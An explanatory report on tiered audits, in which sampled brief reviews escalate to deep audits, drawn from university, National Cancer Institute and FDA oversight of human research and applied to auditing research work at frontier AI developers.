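# Tiered audits: sampled reviews that escalate to deep audits when auditors are few

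## What a tiered audit is and why auditors use one

A tiered audit is a way to check a large body of work with few auditors. They briefly review a sample of the work and examine in depth only the parts where a brief review or a complaint has raised a concern. Universities, cancer trial networks and drug regulators oversee research on people in roughly this way. Recent proposals would apply similar designs to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

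Ohio State University uses the first half of this design, the sampled review. Each fiscal year, its research oversight office picks some active studies with Excel's random function. Staff then compare recruitment, eligibility, signed consent forms and data storage with what the institutional review board, the ethics committee for research on people, approved. The office completed 75 reviews in fiscal year 2021, and 30% led to an amendment or an event report. The common errors are mundane, such as a participant signing the wrong version of a consent form or a study's staff list including someone who has left the university.

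Temple University's *SOP* (2019), a written procedure for the same kind of monitoring, illustrates the second half. Every quarter, staff draw studies pseudorandomly from the list of approved ones, review the consent forms, enrolment logs and drug records, and grade the result as acceptable, in need of follow-up, or unacceptable. One flagrant deviation is enough for the lowest grade. If a finding points to possible harm to participants, the monitor reports it at once to the chief research compliance officer and the chair of the review board. Either of them, among others, can prompt a *for-cause audit*, which starts from a specific concern rather than the quarterly draw. An investigator who doesn't answer requests to schedule the routine visit may also get one.

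### The terms

A *case* is the unit that auditors examine. At both universities it is a study, and in other programmes it is a patient record, a training run or a research contribution. The *audit frame* is the list of cases from which auditors draw their sample. At Temple this is the list of currently approved studies, so auditors cannot sample a study that nobody submitted for approval.

A *focused review* is the short first-tier check that each sampled case gets. A *deep audit* is the long second-tier examination. An *escalation trigger* is the rule or judgement that sends a case to a deep audit, either from a focused review or directly from a complaint or incident. Temple uses both rules and judgement, with grades that follow written criteria and officials who decide whether a problem warrants a for-cause audit. The trigger has to be narrower than "something was wrong", because at Ohio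 State that rule would have sent 22 or 23 of the 75 reviewed studies to a deep audit, many of them perhaps over paperwork.

A short review can miss a real problem or flag a case that has none. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a review flags a case that has the problem, and the *false-positive rate* is the probability that it flags a case that does not. How much either matters depends on the *failure rate*, the share of all cases that have the problem. *Coverage* is the share of all cases, or of problem cases, that the audit reaches. It helps to ask which share someone means, and for which tier, because a programme can review 40% of its cases briefly and 5% in depth.

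### Why capacity leads to two tiers

*Auditor capacity* is the number of hours qualified auditors have available in a period, and it usually determines the size of an audit programme. One revision of the University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *1.21 Post-Approval Monitoring of Research* sets an expected minimum of twelve routine audits a year, but makes the actual number "contingent on available manpower". In another revision, the expected minimum is eight.

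Deep audits take much more time than light ones. According to the University of Iowa's *Compliance Monitoring Visit Handout* (2019), a monitoring visit takes about two hours, not counting the report that follows. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) gives figures for deeper inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which are old but show the scale. Inspecting one clinical investigator inside the United States took 70 hours, including preparation and write-up. The agency's drug centre carried out about 350 investigator inspections a year, enough to cover little more than 1% of the more than 30,000 investigators. Inspecting everyone once, at 70 hours each, would have taken 2.1 million hours.

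An office with fixed hours can look briefly at many cases or closely at a few. In an invented example, an office has 720 hours and a frame of 200 studies, of which 20 have a serious problem (a failure rate of 10%). A focused review takes 4 hours, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A deep audit takes 40 hours and, for simplicity, is assumed to always reach the right answer. The office draws its studies at random, and the figures are averages.

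| How the office spends 720 hours | Focused reviews | Deep audits | Problem studies reached | Problem studies confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audits only | 0 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Focused reviews only | 180 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Two tiers | 80 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |

An office that does only deep audits covers too few studies to include many of the bad ones. With focused reviews alone it can check nearly every study, but it ends up with 22 or 23 flagged studies, about eight of them sound, and no time left to find out which. In a tiered audit, the office spends 320 hours on 80 focused reviews, which flag ten studies on average, 6.4 rightly and 3.6 wrongly. The remaining 400 hours is enough time to audit all ten in depth.

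The gain comes entirely from the short review being better than chance. If reviewers flagged 12.5% of sound and faulty studies alike, the same 720 hours would still cover 80 reviews and ten deep audits, but the audits would confirm only one problem study on average. The office would find more by skipping the first tier and spending all its hours on deep audits. Whether a four-hour review really has a sensitivity of 80% has to be tested for each kind of work, and the gain depends heavily on it.

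### Two origins

The statistical side of the idea comes from factory inspection. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, lists double sampling among the basic concepts that Harold Dodge and his colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. Dodge and Romig (1929) wrote in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* that the aim was to protect the buyer from defective material at the least inspection expense. That first paper dealt with a single sample. Dodge and Romig (1941) presented the two-step version, with tables for use on the shop floor, in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*.

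An inspector takes a first sample from a lot, a batch of similar pieces made under the same conditions, and counts the defects. If the count is no higher than a lower limit, $c_1$, the inspector accepts the lot. If it is above a higher limit, $c_2$, the inspector checks every remaining piece. If it is above $c_1$ but no higher than $c_2$, the inspector takes a second sample and accepts the lot if the combined count is still no higher than $c_2$. Otherwise, the inspector checks the rest of the lot. With limits of 1 and 7, for example, the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has zero or one defects, takes a second sample if it has two to seven, and inspects the whole lot if it has eight or more. In one worked case with those limits, a lot of 1,000 pieces of which 5% are defective has a 10% chance of being accepted without full inspection (5.8% on the first sample and 4.2% on the second).

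In the range Dodge and Romig found most useful in practice, double sampling generally required over 10% less inspection than single sampling, and sometimes as much as 50% less. But they acknowledged that interrupting work and handling the product a second time also cost money, which often made single sampling the better choice.

Their arithmetic also has a warning for anyone tempted to make the first look as small as possible. With a single sample of $n$ pieces from a lot of $N$, the average amount of inspection is

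$$n + P \times (N - n)$$

where $P$ is the chance that a lot of normal quality fails the sample and goes to full inspection. Take lots of 1,000 in which 0.45% of pieces are normally defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed gives the buyer the same protection as a sample of 170 with two allowed. But the smaller sample fails 28.7% of perfectly ordinary lots, so the average rises to 340 inspected pieces per lot, against 205 for the larger one. Auditors face the same sum. Hours that they save on a crude focused review can come back, with interest, as deep audits of sound cases.

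The analogy has limits. A factory inspector who is in doubt checks more pieces from the same lot, while an auditor examines the same case more closely. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect (a sensitivity of 100%). That is reasonable when a gauge either fits or doesn't, but an auditor who has one afternoon to read a stack of consent forms can't assume it.

The other origin is research oversight, where the type of review depends on what prompts it rather than on statistics. The January 2024 procedures of the Office for Human Research Protections, part of the US health department (HHS), separate investigations from evaluations. Investigations respond to substantiated allegations or other signs that an institution has broken the rules. Evaluations take place without any such sign, at institutions the office picks for reasons such as their research volume or history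 of incidents. A complaint can therefore lead to an investigation without any sampling. If staff conducting an evaluation remotely need more information, they may add a visit.

"For-cause" describes why an audit began, not how deep it goes. The FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) separates the reason for an inspection from its scope. An inspection may follow from a marketing application, a periodic schedule or a complaint, and it may cover all of a site's operations or only some. For-cause inspections do tend to be more searching. According to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), FDA staff normally announce routine inspections of clinical trials in advance and concentrate on particular trials, whereas for-cause inspections are normally unannounced and may cover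 several trials at one site. In a tiered audit, auditors use routine reviews to look for the kind of concern that would justify a for-cause audit, and finding one triggers the second tier.

### Learning how common problems are, and catching each one

Auditors may promise to find out whether problems are common, or to catch every serious problem. Reviews that do the first well can still miss many serious problems.

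Auditors can estimate how common problems are from a random sample, even if it covers only a small share of cases. Ohio State chose its 75 studies at random, so the 30% is a usable estimate for its active studies in general, give or take about ten percentage points. It estimates how often a review leads to a correction, so the true failure rate is higher if reviewers overlook problems.

Catching each problem is much harder, because the auditors have to sample the bad case and then recognise it. In the invented office above, each problem study has a 40% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, an 80% chance of being flagged, so its overall chance of being caught is 32%. On average, the audits miss 13.6 of the 20 problem studies, 12 because they aren't sampled and 1.6 because the reviewer sees nothing wrong. Yet the *detection probability*, the chance that the programme finds at least one problem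 case in the period, is above 99.9%. The head of that office could truthfully say that the audits are almost certain to find a serious problem if there are 20 of them, even though the audits would miss about two thirds of those problems on average.

Dodge and Romig wrote that sampling suits situations where the purpose is not to make sure that each piece conforms. They warned that it may not suit characteristics of vital importance where full inspection is feasible. They used the number of defects in a sample only to decide what the inspector did next, not to estimate the quality of the lot. Their tables limited how much bad product got through, either by keeping the chance of accepting a bad lot small or by capping the long-run average. Such a limit is useful for telephone parts, where a few bad ones are merely a nuisance, but it is much less reassuring when one missed case could do serious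 damage by itself.

The two aims also call for different ways of selecting cases. *Risk-based selection* means choosing cases because some sign suggests that a problem is more likely or would be more harmful. It suits the aim of catching problems, but the results no longer describe the whole frame. According to the Institute of Medicine report, the FDA tried to inspect the sites that contributed most to a trial's result, which "precludes generalization" to investigators as a whole. In 1997, 3.3% of 302 domestic inspections found major deviations, but that figure doesn't show what share of the 30,000 investigators had them.

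Auditors who want both to follow trends and to find rare failures have to divide their sample. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, suggest doing so inside AI developers. Auditors would question researchers about work they are responsible for, much of it written by AI, to find out whether the researchers understand it. The auditors would ideally be embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. They would pick some of the work at random to follow trends, and would rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

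### Other meanings of "tier"

Bodkin and colleagues also use the word "tier", but for how well contributors must understand their work. Contributors need a deep understanding of the design and code, familiarity with the findings, and only a limited grasp of why the model behaves as it does internally. A single ninety-minute meeting can cover all three tiers, so "deep understanding" in this sense is unrelated to a deep audit.

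The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also differ from the tiers of a tiered audit. They rank whole engagements by how long the auditors stay and how much they may see, and so by how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion. The lowest level typically takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on outside access to the model, plus some documents and interviews. The next takes at least months and adds partial access to the system's internals, extensive internal documentation and some continuous monitoring. A developer chooses one level for the whole engagement, whereas in a tiered audit, what someone finds in each case determines whether that case goes to the second tier. One engagement at the second assurance level could contain a tiered audit, with focused reviews of forty training runs and deep audits of three.

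## How research oversight samples and escalates

Universities, the US National Cancer Institute and the FDA all combine routine checks with for-cause audits, but they differ in what they choose to audit. Universities audit a small share of their studies. The cancer institute requires an audit of every hospital or clinic that enrols people in its trials, but each audit covers only a sample of the participants there. FDA inspectors mainly check the data behind applications to sell new products, usually after the trials have ended.

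### Universities

Each quarter, Temple University staff pick studies pseudorandomly, but on the basis of characteristics such as risk and type of research. Staff at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) also weight their selection. Under UNMC's *Post-Approval Monitoring of Research* (2025), the revision with the minimum of eight routine reviews a year, they choose studies at random but concentrate on four categories: studies that investigators started themselves, studies that meet the university's criteria for closer monitoring, studies with vulnerable participants, and studies that pose more than minimal risk. This is a mild form of risk-based selection, so the results don't describe the university's research as a whole.

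A study must also have been enrolling participants for at least a year before Nebraska's staff can pick it, so they don't visit studies with almost nothing in the files. But a team that misreads its own eligibility criteria can enrol the wrong people for a year with no chance of a routine visit, and a study that finishes sooner can never be picked.

Both universities save staff time by asking investigators to check their own studies. Temple sends a self-assessment checklist to ten principal investigators at least once a quarter, or at least 40 a year. Each investigator has 14 business days to go through the study file and return the form. Staff read the answers and contact the investigator if something needs clarifying or reporting. At Nebraska, the research team may review its own study before a routine visit, and the reviewer may use the result to decide where to look.

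Self-assessment takes very little of the office's time, and it probably works well for honest mistakes such as an expired form. But an investigator who has kept something from the review board has no reason to report it on a checklist. Temple treats silence as a warning sign, so an investigator who ignores the checklist or requests to schedule a visit can face a for-cause audit. At Nebraska, failing to cooperate with monitoring may itself count as serious noncompliance. Without such rules, investigators could easily avoid a bad review by not responding.

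During a Temple visit, the reviewer checks the study's regulatory documents, screening and enrolment logs, data forms, the original records behind those forms, signed consents, and the logs for drugs, devices and laboratory samples. Temple expects records to be ready for audit at all times. If a document is missing, the team may go and find it, but the reviewer still notes that it wasn't in the file. At Nebraska, the reviewer may also watch a consent conversation or interview participants, if a senior official or the review board asks for it and the participants agree. This helps the reviewer judge whether people understood what they were signing, which the files can't show.

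Most of Nebraska's escalation triggers come from outside the routine sample. They include known noncompliance, complaints, monitoring reports by drug companies or federal agencies, and concerns the board has when reading a study's annual renewal form, an incident report or a report of harm to a participant. The board, its executive chair or the official responsible for research at the institution can then order a for-cause audit. This second tier doesn't have to be longer or more technical than the first, because it follows the same procedure as a routine review. But the visit may be unannounced if the official responsible for research authorises that, and the full board reviews the report.

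When a reviewer finds apparent noncompliance, the investigator has to file an incident report with a plan for correcting it. If participants may be at unacceptable risk, the reviewer refers the matter to the board's chair at once, and the university may suspend or end the study. Temple's investigators send the board the written findings, their response and any corrective plan, and must separately list each incident they had not reported before. Temple's staff also check all results for trends every quarter. This is a sensible use of a small sample, since six wrong consent forms in different departments suggest bad instructions rather than isolated errors.

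The share of studies reviewed can't be calculated from either procedure, because neither includes a count of active studies, and Temple's doesn't set a number of routine reviews per quarter either. Eight reviews a year would cover 8% of 100 active studies but 0.8% of 1,000. With 400 active studies, the average wait for a review would be 50 years, so most studies would never have one. With minimums this low, a university has to rely on people reporting problems for most of its detection, and routine reviews serve more as education and as a reminder that a study could be reviewed.

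### The National Cancer Institute

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs much of its clinical research through a network of research groups, which enrol participants at hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Each group audits the sites that enrol people for it. An NCI office, the Clinical Trials Monitoring Branch, sets the rules, reviews the audit reports and sometimes sends an observer. *NCI Guidelines for Auditing Clinical Trials* (2025) contains the rules in force since August 2025.

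A site normally gets its first audit within 18 months of enrolling its first participant, or sooner if it enrols quickly. After that, the group must audit it at least once every 36 months. The National Cancer Institute's *Guidelines for Auditing of Clinical Trials for Cooperative Groups, CCOP Research Bases* (2012) already set this interval. The institute has required on-site monitoring since 1982, and it checks every year whether each group is keeping to the schedule. A site therefore can't avoid an audit by chance, as is possible at a university, and the sampling takes place within the site instead.

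#### Which participants the auditors pick

The group's statistics, operations or data office chooses at least four trials at the site, if there are that many, favouring those that enrol many people or could support a drug's approval. It then selects at least 10% of the participants who joined since the last audit, rounded up, so a clinic with 12 new participants has at least two audited. The 10% minimum applies separately to treatment trials, advanced imaging trials, and cancer control or prevention trials. The group must also include at least one participant from every registration trial, meaning a trial intended to support an application for marketing approval. The smallest sites, which the network treats as branches of a larger one, only need to contribute a representative sample.

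The site learns four to six weeks before the audit which participants the auditors have picked. SWOG (2026), one of the network's groups, schedules an audit three to four months ahead and sends the case list four to six weeks ahead. The notice gives staff time to assemble thick medical records from several departments, and also to repair them.

To counter that, the auditors must add at least one *unannounced case* if the site has enrolled enough people. Staff find out about it the day before or on the day. The auditors may check only consent and eligibility for that participant, a narrower review than the announced cases get, but then the case doesn't count towards the 10%.

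However, the requirement to review an unannounced case doesn't apply to audits that the group conducts remotely or away from the site, because of limitations in the systems. SWOG audits most affiliates of its main members, and most components of its community sites, off site together with the parent institution. Under the NCI's exception, these sites would normally have weeks of notice of every record the auditors will open. They are often smaller sites, where one careless coordinator may handle everything.

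#### What they check and how they grade it

An audit has three components. In the regulatory documents, auditors check ethics approvals, consent form wording, and the log of which staff may perform which tasks. In the pharmacy, they track the study drug from delivery to patient to disposal. For each selected participant, they compare what the site reported to the research group with the original medical records. They check whether the person consented and was eligible, the treatment followed the trial's plan, the tumour measurements support the claimed response, and the site reported side effects.

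Auditors sort what they find into three levels. A *critical* deficiency harms participants' rights, their safety or the integrity of the data, such as a consent form the participant never signed or the wrong drug. A *major* deficiency makes the resulting data questionable, such as a dose that is off by more than 10% or an outdated consent form. A *lesser* deficiency has no significant effect on the study's outcome or interpretation. An outdated consent form, one of the mundane errors at Ohio State, would count as major under these definitions. Rates of "major deficiencies" are comparable between programmes only if the programmes define the term the same way.

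Each component then gets its own rating. "Acceptable" allows a few lesser deficiencies. One uncorrected major deficiency, or several lesser ones, lowers the rating to "acceptable, needs follow-up". A component is "unacceptable" if it has one critical deficiency, several major ones, or lesser ones that recur in most of the records. A site can stay "acceptable" despite a major deficiency if it found and fixed the problem before it heard about the audit, has a dated plan to prove it, and has not repeated the mistake. This gives sites a reason to look for their own errors, and SWOG's *Internal Quality Assurance Program* (2023) recommends that sites run internal audits because the official ones are infrequent.

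The NCI acknowledges that pharmacy problems are hard to sort into the three levels, so auditors mark each item as compliant, non-compliant or critically non-compliant, and have discretion over minor problems. An untraceable chain of custody for a study drug is enough for a rating of "unacceptable".

#### What happens after a bad audit

The research group files preliminary findings within one business day and a final report within 70 days of the start of the audit. If a component needs follow-up or is unacceptable, the site must write a corrective plan, which the group has to submit within another 45 days. The plan can therefore arrive almost four months after the audit starts without being late. If it is late, the site gets five business days' grace before the group stops it from enrolling anyone new. When the late site is an affiliate, the group also stops enrolment at its parent institution,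 which gives the parent a strong reason to make sure the affiliate's plan is on time.

An unacceptable rating also leads to a re-audit of that component, usually within a year. If the same component fails twice in a row, the NCI's rules put the site on probation. The group then watches the site's enrolment and data more closely, may assign it a mentor, and receives a plan for fixing the underlying problems. If re-audits still don't show improvement, the group may expel the site. A single critical deficiency leads directly to suspension of the investigator, the site or both.

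When a factory lot failed, the inspector in Dodge and Romig's second stage checked the remaining pieces of that lot. The NCI's re-audit instead mainly tests whether a site has improved. After a failed review of participants' records, the NCI wants it done within a year or once enough *new* participants have enrolled. The nine in ten older records that the first audit didn't sample may stay unread, even though the failed audit is good evidence that some of them have the same problems.

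For-cause audits are separate from this cycle and can happen at any site at any time, when quality checks find irregularities or someone alleges misconduct. A research group must tell the monitoring branch immediately if it reasonably suspects deliberate misrepresentation, even without proof. The NCI and the group then choose the auditors together, may invite other federal agencies, and can give the site less notice of the records they want to see. It seems right to require less evidence for a report than for a finding, because a coordinator who had to prove fabrication before reporting it would have to do the deep audit alone.

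#### What a tenth of the participants can reveal

Suppose a site has enrolled 100 people since its last audit, and the auditors review ten of those people's records, chosen at random. If half of the 100 records have a serious problem, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is above 99.9%. The chance falls to about 42% if five records have a serious problem, and to 10% if only one does. These figures assume that the auditors recognise the problem when they see it.

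So the programme is good at finding badly run sites but poor at finding isolated bad records. That may be good enough for the National Cancer Institute's main objective of verifying data that could change a trial's results, since one wrong record among hundreds rarely changes them. It is less reassuring for the participant whose record is wrong. Invented data are even harder to find, because a fabricator can make the medical record and the report agree. The institute warns that "purposeful fraud may be very difficult to detect" and that some errors will remain whatever the auditors do.

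### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA has to watch many more trials than the NCI, and no federal rule sets the number of inspections it must make. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2007) describes how three FDA centres, for drugs, biological products and medical devices, decided which investigators, companies and ethics boards to inspect. Inspectors from a separate field office then made the visits.

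The centres assigned routine *surveillance inspections*, mostly to verify data from completed trials. They assigned *directed inspections* for a particular reason, such as a complaint, problems at an earlier inspection or at similar sites, a risky treatment, or one investigator enrolling an unusual number of people. "Directed" is therefore broader than "for-cause", since a sign of risk such as high enrolment can prompt an inspection without any accusation. Surveillance inspections made up 75% of the inspections in fiscal years 2000 to 2005.

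The most common reason for surveillance is an application to market a product, so the FDA's timetable is partly commercial. According to *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, companies pay fees towards the review and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. For a brand-name drug, the FDA aims to meet within 45 days of receiving the application to plan the review, including which sites to inspect, and to finish the whole process within ten months of filing.

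During the period the inspector general reviewed, these inspections generally took priority over all other inspections of clinical research. The centres couldn't predict how many applications would arrive, and 11 of 19 district supervisors said the resulting assignments made it harder to manage their resources. An auditor who wants time to follow up concerns would have to set aside hours that can't be used for deadline-driven work like this.

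Inspectors usually verified the data two or three years after the trials had ended. By then they could still stop the FDA from approving a drug based on bad data, but it was too late to protect the people who had taken part. None of the three centres tracked whether an inspected trial was still running, so the HHS Office of Inspector General could not work out how many inspections happened early enough to protect participants.

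#### About 1% of trial sites

The inspector general also wanted to know what share of trial sites the FDA reached, and found that the FDA had no list of them. His office had to build an estimate. The centres had received 15,268 applications to begin testing a drug or device on people in the six years. From a public registry, the office drew a random sample of trials, 107 of which were usable, and found an average of 23 sites per trial. Multiplying the two gives

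$$15{,}268 \times 23 \approx 350{,}000 \text{ sites.}$$

Against these, the FDA had made 2,855 inspections that involved visiting a site, or about 0.8%.

The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 15 to 31 sites per trial, which puts the share between 0.6% and 1.2%. The registry mainly covered trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, which may differ in size from other trials. The calculation also counts one trial per application, so if many applications led to several trials, the true share was lower. Coverage was low even allowing for these uncertainties, because a 5% share would require a total of only about 57,000 sites, or fewer than four per application.

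This 1% also covers six years. The Institute of Medicine's earlier figure of little more than 1% isn't comparable because it covered a single year and counted investigators rather than sites. An investigator who runs trials for 20 years is more likely to be inspected than a site that takes part in one trial.

Coverage was no better abroad, where the FDA inspected less than 1% of trial sites, according to a later inspector general's report described in *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* (Psychiatric News, 2010). If inspectors find violations at a foreign site, the FDA can only refuse to use the data, according to the 2007 report.

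Trials have other protections besides inspections. The company behind a trial must monitor its own sites, and an ethics board must approve the research and review it again at least once a year. The FDA also reviews the plan before the trial starts, which it told the inspector general was its most important step, but that review can't show whether anyone follows the plan.

#### Ethics boards

One ethics board may oversee hundreds of trials, so inspecting boards looks like an efficient use of inspectors. The FDA made 1,284 board inspections in the six years, an average of 214 a year. Using a database of 3,579 boards that oversee federally sponsored research, the inspector general estimated that the FDA reached at most about 6% of boards a year. The true share was probably smaller, because the database left out boards that handle only privately funded trials. Annual inspections fell from 278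 in 2002 to 163 in 2005. For the device centre, the field office missed the deadline in 60% of cases.

By 2023 there were fewer boards, but routine inspections still covered few of them. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States under the health department's oversight. One agency within the department aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. Even at four a year, inspecting every board once would take about 575 years. *IRBs Need More Monitoring* (Wechsler, 2023) put the number of active US trials that the boards have to watch at about 21,000.

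The agencies did few inspections and, more strikingly, had never examined how many they needed. A small sample can be adequate if it is meant to show whether boards in general do their job, or if complaints reliably expose the worst ones. But someone has to argue that the sample is adequate and check that argument. GAO recommended annual risk assessments of whether the agencies routinely inspect enough boards, and the department agreed.

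#### Fewer inspections, and too few inspectors

The FDA's drug-related inspections of clinical research peaked in fiscal year 2017 and then declined. Officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors, according to GAO's 2024 report. The agency had about 100 inspectors for this work, and a new one can take up to a year to be ready to inspect alone. Many leave, citing low pay and constant travel. Between fiscal year 2018 and July 2023, the FDA did not complete about 30% of one common type of inspection within the requested time. During the pandemic, it began to review documents remotely and share information with foreign regulators. These methods can replace some of what inspectors learn from records, but less of what they learn by walking around a clinic.

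#### Who decides that a finding is serious

After a visit, the inspector recommends one of three classifications. "No action indicated" means few or no violations. "Voluntary action indicated" means violations worth recording but not serious enough for the FDA to require a response. "Official action indicated" means violations serious enough for a warning letter or worse. The centre that ordered the inspection reads the report and makes the final decision, and the centres often disagreed with the inspectors, as the HHS Office of Inspector General found for fiscal years 2000 to 2005:

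| | Drug centre | Device centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections with a recommended classification | 2,090 | 1,506 |
| Inspector recommended official action | 195 (9%) | 271 (18%) |
| Centre changed that recommendation | 133 of 195 (68%) | 62 of 271 (23%) |
| Inspector recommended no action | 567 (27%) | 547 (36%) |
| Centre changed that recommendation | 145 of 567 (26%) | 84 of 547 (15%) |
| Files with official action as the final result | 67 | 214 |

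The centres mostly changed "official action" to "voluntary action", either because they and the agency's lawyers had decided that the violations did not justify a warning letter or because the investigator had promised to correct them. The drug centre also found violations in about a quarter of the cases where the inspector had recommended no action.

Some disagreement is healthy because a second reader catches mistakes and keeps standards consistent across 19 districts. But 18 of the 19 district supervisors said the centres rarely or never gave feedback on inspection reports. An inspector who doesn't know what the centre considers serious may collect evidence for the wrong charge or stop collecting too early. In a tiered audit, the same gap between the person who inspects and the person who decides would occur at the escalation trigger.

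The gap remained a decade later. The FDA classified 3% of its drug-related inspections between fiscal years 2012 and 2020 as having found serious deficiencies. GAO interviewed 15 inspectors, who were frustrated that problems they had identified, such as failures to follow the research plan, did not lead to more serious classifications. This was partly because the regulations for a common type of study that supports generic drugs didn't require researchers to keep records or follow the study's plan, so inspectors had little to cite. The FDA has started to revise those rules.

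Serious findings also had limited consequences. Of the 348 inspections in the inspector general's file review that ended in official action, 244 led to a warning letter and 57 to a milder letter, while the FDA moved to disqualify someone in 26 cases and threw out data in two. A letter works only if the recipient complies, and checking that takes another visit. The device centre, the only one with usable figures, made 36 follow-up inspections for 1,048 inspections that had found violations, though many of those violations were too minor to need one. Even so, this is a large contrast with the NCI, where a re-audit is mandatory after an unacceptable rating.

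### The cases that nobody audited

The FDA's 3% does not mean that 97% of trials are fine, though it is easy to read it that way. Similar figures date back to at least 1997, when 3.3% of domestic inspections found major deviations. The drug centre's 67 official actions in the table are also about 3% of its inspections. The mix of inspections varied, but the similarity might still seem reassuring.

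In the same table, field inspectors wanted official action in 9% of the drug centre's inspections, but only 3% ended with it. At the device centre, about 14% ended with official action. Device trials may be worse, the device centre may choose riskier sites, or it may apply a lower threshold. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the drug centre's stable 3% could reflect a stable threshold as easily as a stable level of misconduct.

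The FDA did not choose the sites it visited at random, so even a perfect classification of them would not establish the failure rate at the others. Suppose that 3% of the 2,855 visited sites, or about 86, had serious problems. The inspection results would fit equally well with a rate of 1%, 3% or 9% among the remaining 347,000 or so, which would mean about 3,500, 10,400 or 31,000 more sites with serious problems.

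It's unclear whether the selection makes the rate too high or too low. Directed inspections go to sites with known problems, which pushes the rate above the average. Inspections for marketing applications go to trials that a company thought good enough to submit, at sites that knew an inspector might come, which may push it below. A trial that a company abandoned halfway, perhaps because it was going badly, leads to no application and so doesn't get this kind of routine inspection.

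More inspections of the same kind would not solve this. A few hundred visits to randomly chosen sites would give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than several thousand visits to sites behind new products. The device centre's database had a category for inspections selected by probability sampling, so the agency was already familiar with the idea.

The NCI's approach falls in between. Its research groups must audit every site, so hospitals are audited even if their trials don't support a marketing application. Within a site, though, audits emphasize important and fast-enrolling trials, so the sampled records may not resemble the rest. To estimate the error rate across all its participants, a group would have to give more weight to records from other trials or draw some of the 10% purely at random.

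## Listing the cases and choosing which to review

Before a review can start, someone has to decide what counts as one case, list all the cases and choose which to review. The first decision is easy in research on people, because a study has a protocol and a participant has a file. Work at an AI developer isn't divided into such clear units, and the choice of unit affects what the audit can find.

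### What counts as one case

The candidates range from a single code change to the decision to release a model.

| Case | What a reviewer can judge | Weakness as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Whether someone read and tested a piece of code | Huge numbers, mostly trivial, with little sign of their purpose |
| Experiment | Whether the results support the conclusion | Abandoned ones may leave few records |
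| Training run | The data, settings and approvals behind a model | A large run combines the work of many teams |
| Release decision | Whether the evidence justified the release | Few per year, and none for models used only inside the company |
| Incident | How the company responded | Includes only problems that somebody noticed |

Programmers usually submit code changes as *pull requests*, bundles of edits that a colleague can check before they are merged into the shared code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open and counted between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. An office that could review 100 of a quarter's pull requests would cover at most 0.2% of them. The bigger problem is that many of those 100 reviews would go to spelling corrections and routine updates.

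Drawing from pull requests is also more likely to select whoever splits work into the most pieces. In the same data, 42 accounts had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which usually means automation. Such an account has at least 30 times as many chances of being selected as a programmer who merged ten, even if the programmer's ten matter more.

When units are small, reviewers can also miss a problem that comes from a combination of them. Suppose one change moves a set of test questions into a shared folder, and another, three weeks later, adds that folder to the training data. Together they let the model train on its own test questions, but a reviewer who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

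A unit can also be too large. If a release rests on 200 experiments, a reviewer with four hours will read only the summary, and an overall verdict of "adequate" can easily hide one bad experiment. Readers also can't interpret a failure rate without knowing the unit. Suppose a company makes five releases, each resting on 200 experiments, and ten of the 1,000 experiments are seriously flawed. The failure rate is 1% if the unit is the experiment. If the unit is the release, the rate is 20% when all ten flawed experiments belong to one release and 100% when every release has at least one.

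A list of release decisions would also leave out models that are not publicly deployed. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that some recent incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed. A list of incidents is even worse for estimating how common problems are, because something has already gone wrong in every case on it, so incidents work better as triggers for escalating to a deep audit.

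Bodkin and colleagues choose a unit in between, the *contribution*, which is a meaningful piece of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs and has a person or team accountable for it. Examples include a new training recipe or a completed experiment with its conclusions. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect rather than its size, so it may include many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous runs by AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, including the parts that AI did.

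The contribution seems the right unit for most purposes, but someone has to decide where one contribution ends and the next begins, whereas a computer can count pull requests. A team that decides for itself could hide an awkward experiment by counting it as part of a large and otherwise dull project. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors identify the contributions themselves as they follow the work, which is safer but takes auditor time.

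Another option is to sample in two stages. The National Cancer Institute's research groups first choose a site and then sample participants within it. An auditor at a developer could sample training runs and then a few of the experiments behind each, which would let the auditor examine experiments in detail while keeping the context of the whole run.

### Work that is missing from the list

A case missing from the audit frame can't be selected, so no later step can catch it. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires every unit in the population to have a chance of selection. A larger sample doesn't help if the list is incomplete. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, gives the example of auditors writing to every customer in a company's books to confirm what the customer owes. The auditors can't rely on this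 to reveal debts that the company never recorded.

Some gaps come from innocent rules about what belongs on the list. Temple draws from currently approved studies, and Nebraska waits until a study has enrolled participants for a year. Northeastern University's *Guidance* (2024) is broader and makes every active study on people eligible for audit, including those that an outside ethics board oversees. It also covers studies that closed within the past three months, so an investigator can't avoid a routine audit by closing a study the week before. A developer's list needs similar rules for experiments that a team finished or abandoned since the last draw, because the abandoned work may have produced the awkward results.

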